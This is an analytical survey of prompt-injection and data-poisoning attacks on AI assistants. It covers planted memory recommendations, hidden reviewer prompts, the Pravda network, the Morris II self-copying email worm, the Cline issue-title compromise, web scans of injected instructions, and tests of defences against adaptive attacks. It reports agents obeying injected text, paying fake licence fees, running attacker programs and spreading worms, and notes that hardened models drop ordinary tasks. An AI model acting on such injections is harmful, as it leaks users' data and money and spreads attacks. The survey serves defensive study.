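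### Companies that plant recommendations

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding a second instruction to the request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant that saves this to its memory may favour the company in later conversations.

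Microsoft's researchers found the instructions by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store a whole advertisement in the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, which are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

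The companies aimed this attack at real people's assistants, but Microsoft counted only attempts. It gives no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in Copilot. The count of 31 companies is probably far too low, because a search of email misses buttons on websites and promotional instructions hidden in the text of web pages.

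As in the CoSnitch attack, the link puts an outsider's words into the user's own message. Here the user wants part of the message, the summary, so the assistant can't simply reject the whole request. The user can see the full prompt by hovering over the button, and can delete the memory afterwards. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may extend that trust to its comment section, where anyone can write.

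### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers get a chatbot to write the review. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei revealed that some authors were trying to exploit this by hiding instructions in their papers for language models to give only positive reviews or leave out criticism. *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (Price, 2025) reports that Nikkei found such instructions in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries. The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review* reports that the authors wrote them in white on a white background, often in tiny type.

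The commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* counts 18 such papers and treats the practice as a new form of research misconduct. One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the instruction as a legitimate test of whether reviewers followed the rules. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo who similarly defended the instruction as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use A.I."

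The complaint about reviewers has some basis. Smithsonian Magazine also reports that a researcher, Poisot, received a review that still contained a chatbot's remark about having improved the review's clarity. But the defence doesn't fit the instructions the authors wrote. When an instruction to praise the paper works, the author gets a good review and the editor sees nothing unusual. An author who wanted to catch lazy reviewers could have asked for something harmless and easy to recognise.

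Authors have also aimed these attacks at reviewers of real papers. Nikkei found that they had planted the instructions, but did not show that a chatbot obeyed one or that a paper was accepted because of it.

### The Pravda network

Planted text can also affect what chatbots tell people even if it contains no instructions. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin propaganda in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A year after the exposure, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

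In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. They put the network's output in 2024 at 3.6 million articles. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda* reports that the chatbots correctly identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

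A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, repeating each question four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. The table compares the two studies. Its details of NewsGuard's method come from Daly, a reporter for United24 Media.

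| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles of prompt | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Use of Pravda sites as sources | By 7 of the 10 chatbots | In 8% of answers, by 2 of the 4 chatbots |

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of theirs from NewsGuard, but another three concerned broad claims that the press had already debunked many times. They accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and of not publishing the full set of prompts or the rules for sorting answers. They also say NewsGuard counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. This accusation is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate figure for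 debunked claims, but nobody can check how NewsGuard sorted the answers without the rules.

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. They argue that if the propagandists had successfully groomed the chatbots, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. All 34 answers that cited the sites were responses to narrow questions, mostly about details that only Pravda sites had reported, and none were responses to the three broad questions. Most of these answers also cast doubt on the claim, and only four used a Pravda link to support it.

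But data voids and grooming can both be at work. Someone who publishes millions of articles on every subject will fill many gaps in reliable coverage without looking for them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. Even if the network doesn't target gaps, its articles could still have an effect where there is little else to find. The sample was also small, since 416 answers to 13 questions provide much less evidence than answers to 416 different questions.

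### Bad search results or poisoned training data

A chatbot can pick up a false claim during training or from a Pravda article it finds while searching the web for an answer. As with a poisoned knowledge base, a bad search result is easier to fix than a claim learned in training, because the developer can block the website.

In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot cited Pravda sites in 28 of its 104 answers, which is direct evidence that its searches returned bad results. The articles contain claims rather than commands, and a chatbot that repeats them is using its sources in the ordinary way, so this is not prompt injection.

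However, search results may not explain every answer that supported a false claim. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 such answers but never cited a Pravda site. The study can't show whether Gemini learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere, used a source without citing it or guessed wrong.

In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab looked for the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, but its evidence does not establish this for the Pravda network. The researchers tested for memorised text on Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

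Their tests on older propaganda had mixed results. When given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, Llama completed the article almost word for word. The article, which made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, was in the archive at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Text in the archive may never reach a model, because developers filter and deduplicate it first. Articles from several sites in a Chinese network didn't even get into the archive. Its crawler saved empty pages because it doesn't run the script that loads the articles.

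Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would survive this process if someone posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the attack on archived pages and multiplied three probabilities:

P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)
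= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many in, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

They also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company, but later training as assistants weakened this preference. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, large assistants would keep little of such a bias, but the experiment tested only much smaller models.

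The Pravda network therefore seems to be attempting both. Chatbots have retrieved its articles, and the articles have reached an archive that developers train on, but nobody has shown that a model learned a false claim from them. If one did, this would be data poisoning without a backdoor. Developers can reduce the risk by filtering their training data. The makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed the network's domains from theirs. But the network copies its material from other sites, so removing its domains doesn't remove the same claims published elsewhere.

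### An email that copies itself

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* that ordinary text can do something similar if enough people have assistants that read and write their email. They named their worm Morris II, after one that spread across the early internet in 1988.

They built email assistants that store every incoming message in a searchable database. When a user writes an email, the assistant retrieves related messages and gives them to the model as background. The worm is a text that tells the model to copy it into whatever the model writes and to add private details from the other messages. If w is this text, p is the private information and the rest is ordinary writing, the model G does the following:

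G(a + w + b) → a′ + w + p + b′

The output still contains w, so it can have the same effect on the next model that reads it. The text also includes a jailbreak, because a model with safety training might otherwise refuse.

The attacker sends one email containing the text, and the recipient's assistant stores it. Nothing happens until the recipient writes to someone about a related subject. The assistant then retrieves the stored email, and the model copies the text and some private details into the new message. The next recipient's assistant stores that message, and the process repeats. The worm sends each person's private details to someone they were already writing to, and not necessarily to the attacker.

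*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a test in which researchers filled the databases with 2,000 real messages from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. In one of the configurations tested, about one in five of the emails that the model wrote compromised a new assistant.

Whether a worm grows depends on how many new assistants each compromised one infects. Suppose an assistant writes n emails to new people before someone removes the worm, and a share s of those people use a vulnerable assistant. At the measured rate, it infects on average

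0.2 × n × s

others, and the worm spreads only if this is more than one. If one recipient in ten had a vulnerable assistant, each compromised assistant would need to write more than 50 such emails. Inside a company where everyone uses the same product, six would be enough.

Cohen and colleagues tested the worm only in a laboratory, to avoid releasing it, so the result is not a disclosed flaw in an existing product. Like EchoLeak, the attack is zero-click, but the assistant still has to store the email, retrieve it later and put the model's text into a message that somebody sends. A user who reads the draft before sending it might notice the extra text.

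They also built a filter that compares a model's input with its output, since a worm has to appear in both. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. If the mailbox assistant wrote 40 replies a day, the filter would raise about three false alarms in a five-day week. Because the filter relies on similarity, a worm that got the model to reword it each time might be harder to catch.

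### Prompt injection as malware

Nassi later joined the security expert Bruce Schneier and two others in arguing that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a term for attacks like this. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published in January, propose treating them as a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Hostile text enters the model's context.
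2. The text overcomes the model's safety training.
3. The model examines what data and tools it can reach.
4. The text gets into a memory or a stored document, so that it lasts.
5. The model fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. The attack moves to other agents, applications or users.
7. The attack achieves its aim, such as stealing data or money.

An attack may skip or combine stages. The scheme is useful because it gives defenders more than one place to stop an attack, whereas the comparison with SQL injection suggests that they can stop one only by keeping hostile text out.

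Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 went through four or five stages, and none went through more. The number that included the sixth stage, known as lateral movement, rose from none of three in 2023 to three of 12 in 2024 and eight of 21 in 2025 and early 2026.

Of the 11 attacks, seven reached another agent, application or user. They include Morris II itself, an experiment in which agents infected one another, and a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code. In the other four, the agent misused permissions it already had, including one in which a calendar invitation got Google Assistant to operate other applications and devices belonging to the same user.

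The rising share is also weak evidence that the danger is growing. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish attacks more elaborate than earlier ones. The trend does show that products have gained more connections for an attack to use. Of the 21 most recent cases, seven involved coding assistants, which can often run commands and read passwords.

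### The Cline compromise

A month after that paper, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular open-source coding assistant. The attack probably began with a prompt injection, and the unauthorised version reached the computers of people who had never seen the injected text.

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, in December 2025 they set up Anthropic's Claude to read and respond to each new issue automatically. Claude could run commands, and the issue's title went directly into its prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write a title that got Claude to run a program of their choice.

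That program could not change Cline's code, but the process shared a store of temporary files with another process, which published a new test version of Cline every night. An attacker could replace some of those files with hostile ones. When the nightly process loaded them, it would run the attacker's code and expose the tokens, or digital keys, that let Cline's developers publish new versions.

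The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found the flaw. *Clinejection* describes Khan's test of the first step on a copy of the project, where Claude ran the planted program every time. Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, followed up several times, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the process within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the service that distributes its command-line version. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working keys. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

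On 17 February, someone used the remaining key to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was one added line that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The Hacker News (2026) describes OpenClaw as a very popular autonomous AI agent that people run on their own machines. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

Cline gives no count of the machines affected. The best available figure comes from the security company StepSecurity, which counted about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of machines could be much lower, because one computer can download a package several times and automated systems often do. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable" rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Khan had warned that the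 flaw put millions of developers at risk, but most of them use Cline as an extension to a code editor, and nobody tampered with the extension.

Cline says that the attacker accessed no user data and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. The harm was therefore small, but only because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same key to distribute a program that stole passwords.

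How the attack began is the least certain part of the story. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared files between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public, but wrote that it was "unclear" whether they got in through an issue title. Khan considered that the most obvious route, and Cline's account also treats it as the cause. The published package was certainly a real attack, and it probably began with prompt injection.

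### Whether a self-copying prompt has spread in the wild

The Cline attack crossed from one system to another, but the injected text did not copy itself. After the first step, only ordinary code and a stolen key passed between systems. The planted recommendations that Microsoft found don't copy themselves either. They spread because companies install the same tools.

Research on worms has continued in 2026, still under controlled conditions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied how hostile text can spread between agents on different platforms, and its researchers disclosed their findings to the software's maintainers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a worm in a contained virtual network. The worm runs its own language model to work out how to break into each new machine, so it doesn't depend on the victim having an assistant.

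In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis* still described Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one seen on public email systems. The worms that Brodt and colleagues list are also demonstrations. An outbreak would probably be easier to notice than a single theft, because each infected assistant would leave copies of the text in other people's mailboxes. The lack of known outbreaks is therefore somewhat better evidence that none has happened than the lack of known victims is for a flaw like EchoLeak.

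## How often injected instructions are found on the open web

Researchers wrote most of the injections behind the known product leaks. To find out what injections other people plant, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). This search and two smaller ones found 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages.

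The 1.2 billion addresses were about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025. Those addresses included 9,676 pages with an injection, spread across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The smaller searches used Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected servers and so find some that no web page links to. The researchers searched these two services only for pages that matched known injections, so those results can't be used to calculate a rate.

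### Separating injections from articles about them

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and got 31,206 matches. Because tutorials, news stories and code examples use the same phrases, two reviewers had to decide whether each text served as an instruction to an AI system or only quoted or described one.

The researchers grouped matches with the same wording and position, and looked at 1,000 groups to learn the common kinds of false match. They then gave similar cases the same label, opened representative pages in a browser and examined the remaining matches one by one. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches from Common Crawl were injections.

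About half of the final total did not go through most of this process, because the researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends before a page. This seems reasonable, since an article about prompt injection would appear in the page itself rather than the header.

The true number of injections is probably much higher. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in unfamiliar or disguised wording, or in images. Common Crawl has little from sites that require a login, and a site could show its instructions only to AI visitors. The search would also miss injections like the one Ma and colleagues added to a to-do list, which never tells the model to ignore anything. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright, but they searched for phrases that do this, so they would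 mostly find injections of that kind.

### What the instructions ask for

Most of the texts are copies or near-copies. They fall into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the injections. The most common one asks for random numbers and appears 3,504 times. Another, which asks the model to repeat a fixed text endlessly, is on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study. One operator or one piece of software could have put it on all of them, although the data shows no coordination. The number of people who plant injections may therefore be far smaller than the number of hosts.

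The table gives the aims that the researchers inferred. An injection can have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
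| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft were requests for the system prompt, and four were requests for other secrets. Another 157 injections contained commands, some of which would delete files or database tables if an agent ran them.

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. Many of these operators seem to want AI scrapers to leave their pages alone, though they use the same technique as an attacker who hides instructions in an email to steal an account number.

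About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, metadata and code comments. Styling hid another 2,703, for example as white text on a white background. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they found only 236 injections that a visitor could see. Hiding text from people is weak evidence of bad intent, though, because a note meant for machines doesn't need to be visible.

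Of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This figure leaves out injections that were removed before October 2025, because the researchers started from pages that still had one at that time. However, 34% of the injections in the displayable part of a page had disappeared by January 2026.

### Whether models obey them

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials.

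| Form of the page | Model obeyed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot that keeps the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The failures happened because some pages were too long for a model's context window. Counting them makes the last two forms look a little safer than they are, but leaving them out raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%. The researchers think structure helps because it gives the model signs that a text is hidden, whereas in plain text the injection looks like any other sentence.

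The rate for plain text may be too low for a different reason. Converting a page to plain text normally removes the headers and comments, so the plain-text versions may not have contained all 100 injections.

Small models followed injected instructions most often, 8% of the time on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Closed commercial models followed them in five of 800 trials across all four forms. In six cases, a model's response identified the injection but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

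These low rates reflect the quality of the injections as well as the strength of the models. Most were fixed texts, apparently not adapted to a particular assistant or task. Gong and colleagues had much more success against recent models by writing each injection to suit the user's request. The test also measured only what the models wrote in a summary, not how often an agent would send a payment or delete a file.

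### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google published a scan of several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Google first searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, then used its Gemini model to classify each text as fitting the surrounding page or out of place, and finished with human review.

Google found mostly pranks, promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI readers away. One prank told assistants to change their tone. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude. Google found no significant number that used the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

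Khodayari and colleagues also found that attempted theft is rare. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide, because both teams searched the same archive with similar phrases and would tend to miss the same things.

Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. As Khodayari and colleagues point out, Google did not estimate how common injections are, and the meaning of the rise depends on how many cases were counted. If the cases were independent, a rise from 50 to 66 could easily be chance, while one from 500 to 660 almost certainly would not be. Copied templates make the figure less certain, since one person can create hundreds of cases at once by adding a line to a large site.

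Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents have become more capable and therefore more valuable targets, and because attackers can use AI to automate their work.

### What security companies saw

Three security companies have reported finding injections on live sites. All three sell products that block such pages and advertised them in their reports, so they have good reason to make the danger look large. This incentive matters most when a report goes beyond describing the injected instructions and makes claims about their effects.

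The main case in the March report by Unit 42 (2026), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, is a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden versions of an instruction telling an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, disguised in different ways so that at least one might get past a filter. The page's author had clearly made an effort and stood to profit. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" of ad review in a heading, but says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

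Unit 42's report describes 12 other cases, including a fake betting site presented as the official one and a page with instructions for agents to buy running shoes. Across all its data, the most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, not by its chance of success, so a hidden comment with instructions for an AI to delete its database counts as "critical", although Google thought a similar command was unlikely to work.

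Sewani of Forcepoint lists ten examples in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* and writes that in every case "a real-world action executes". The evidence is the text on each page, and nothing shows that any agent obeyed it. Some examples also look less sinister than their labels. Sewani classes one as theft of a secret key, but it also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", which suggests a puzzle from a hacking contest. Another, listed as a denial-of-service attack, tells the AI that the copyright owner has forbidden it to answer and that it should write a poem about corn. But one that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal would be serious if an agent with access to payments complied.

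Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, has the best evidence of an organised attempt to make money. Someone built a website with fake documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms so that coding agents would find it. Hidden text told agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The same person had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

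Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it on the site with 26 models. The four that paid were two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money and set no spending limit, so it shows that the site can get an agent to pay, but not that this has happened outside the test. The site's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier schemes. Human visitors see the same payment options, so even a payment of the requested amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

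A second site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and included instructions for models to treat it as the official address. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was also available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it as the only source.

Secondhand reports can present attempted attacks as successful. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents. It describes the two campaigns Zscaler reported as "resulting in financial losses", though Zscaler had not shown that they caused any. Adding up the companies' cases would also count some twice. The PayPal instruction is in both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's, and the running-shoe site is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's.

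### Why OWASP still ranks prompt injection first

Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's list of LLM risks. But it would not have made the 2026 top ten if OWASP had used incident counts alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

The weighting explains how both can be true. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It gave them a quarter of the weight and gave the vote among practitioners the rest. As a simplified illustration, let v be a risk's score in the vote and i its score for incidents, each between 0 and 1. The combined score is

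0.75v + 0.25i

A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A risk with the highest incident score would score higher only if its vote score were above two-thirds.

OWASP explains the gap by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. A simpler explanation is that successful attacks are still rare because few capable people have tried.

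The web scans suggest that few skilled attackers are planting instructions, at least on public pages. A defence inside an assistant doesn't remove hostile text from the web, so if defences were stopping many skilled attackers, the scans should have found many skilled attempts, but they found hardly any. Strong defences may discourage people from trying, but four models still paid in Zscaler's test, so defences are not strong everywhere. The scans also don't cover email, where the text may be better written and aimed at a particular person.

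The two explanations overlap, because training against injections may be why the commercial models in Khodayari and colleagues' test ignored nearly all of them. But those injections were mostly crude, so the result doesn't show how much a skilled attacker would have achieved against models without that training.

The way people record incidents could also lower the count. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP took its incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of harm caused by AI. A vulnerability database usually has one entry for a flaw, however many people exploit it, and a victim may never notice that an assistant has leaked data. An injection that leaks files might also be recorded as a disclosure of sensitive information, which is second on OWASP's list.

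OWASP's explanation is hard to test with incident counts alone, because a high count would support ranking prompt injection first and OWASP has an explanation for a low one. Companies that run assistants could settle much of the question by publishing how many injections they block and how many get through. The number of skilled attempts blocked should be large if defences are holding back a serious threat, while both numbers should be small if attacks are rare.

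## Training models to resist, and measuring whether they do

To stop the mailbox assistant from obeying a stranger's email, a developer can retrain the model, change how the email reaches it, or have another program check the text. The defence must also leave the assistant useful. An assistant can refuse when its own user attempts a jailbreak, but when an email contains an injection, it has to ignore the injected instruction and still summarise the rest. A defence that made it give up on every odd-looking message would stop attacks, but the office worker would soon switch it off.

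### Four kinds of defence and what they cost

Developers teach a model OpenAI's instruction hierarchy by training it on conflicts, such as a tool result that contradicts the system prompt, and favouring answers that follow the higher-ranked text.

Adversarial training uses examples of attacks. Developers plant injections in ordinary tasks and train the model to finish each task anyway. One such method, SecAlign, pairs a good answer to each attacked input x with a hijacked one. Training then widens the gap

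log P(good answer | x) − log P(hijacked answer | x)

compared with the gap in the original model. Meta-SecAlign, which did poorly on Gong and colleagues' subtler injections, is a successor. In a newer method, SecOPD, a teacher model does the task with the injection removed, and the model in training learns to match it with the injection present.

Other defences leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. A screening classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads each input and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Developers can also have a classifier check the assistant's answer or next action before it takes effect.

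*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The table gives percentages of trials, and the first two columns of figures are averages over five fixed kinds of attack.

| Model and defence | Attack succeeded | User's task finished during attack | User's task finished, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no defence | 33.3 | 44.5 | 61.9 |
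| Qwen3-4B, spotlighting | 29.1 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, sandwiching | 17.1 | 49.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard classifier | 10.3 | 25.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIGuard classifier | 3.3 | 33.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 13.5 | 33.1 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 17.7 | 79.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5 | 77.1 | 84.5 |

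After training on attacks, the models resisted almost all of these fixed attacks, but they also abandoned ordinary tasks more often. With no attack present, the Llama model finished 29 of 97 tasks, down from 39, and the larger Qwen model finished 82, down from 91. According to He and colleagues, such training may teach a model to refuse a task or drop a tool call whenever a harmless document contains something phrased as a command.

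When there was no attack, the classifiers did not reduce the number of tasks Qwen3-4B finished, but they reduced the Llama model's total from 39 to 34 with PIGuard and 31 with PromptGuard. Their main drawback appears during an attack, because they discard the whole flagged document, including the facts the user needs. Someone who can add a suspicious sentence to a shared file could therefore stop the assistant from using the file.

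Spotlighting hardly helped Qwen3-4B against an attack that imitates the special tokens around messages. The attack succeeded 45.7% of the time with spotlighting and 46.2% without it.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to follow the instruction hierarchy, and the same five attacks still succeeded against it 47% of the time. The study didn't test a version of the model without this training, so it can't show how much the training helped or how many tasks the model failed because of it. He and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, and other researchers might get better results from competing defences.

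### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look much better than it is. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to each defence, usually over many attempts. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
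|---|---|---|
| Wording or marking of the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Screening classifier | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
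| | MELON | 95% |

A hidden check relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for example, tests whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the suspect text.

The researchers used each original paper's test where they could, so the table doesn't rank the defences. It also doesn't show how much computing power the attacks need, because the researchers deliberately gave the attackers plenty. In the classifier tests, the attacker also saw the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending emails would not. But keeping a defence's workings secret seems to help less than one might hope. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked.

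The main lesson is that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks may only mean that the defence stops those attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break. In their view, no experiment can prove a defence robust; at best, it can show that a serious attempt to break the defence failed. They advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand and to make it easy for others to do so. Automated search alone is not enough, since it succeeded in only 69% of a subset of scenarios, all of which their human contestants had broken.

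Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth using because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections researchers have found on the open web are of that kind.

### Why a larger collection of attacks can train a weaker model

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that training a model on more of the attacks used by stronger attackers doesn't always protect it against them.

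RL-Hammer and PISmith are programs that each train a language model to write injections. Both attacked agents built on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Against the Qwen agent, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The difference was small against the Llama agent, where PISmith collected 1,783 injections and RL-Hammer collected 1,671.

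The researchers then trained each agent on each collection in two ways. Fine-tuning made the agent copy recorded examples of good behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested the trained agents with three attacks not used in training, two of them adaptive, and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
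|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four set-ups. But the test used only 40 pairs of tasks, so each pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The larger collection did worse by eight, one and two pairs, and better by one. Only the eight-pair gap is big, and even that could plausibly be chance. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger model, but much weaker evidence that it tends to produce a weaker one.

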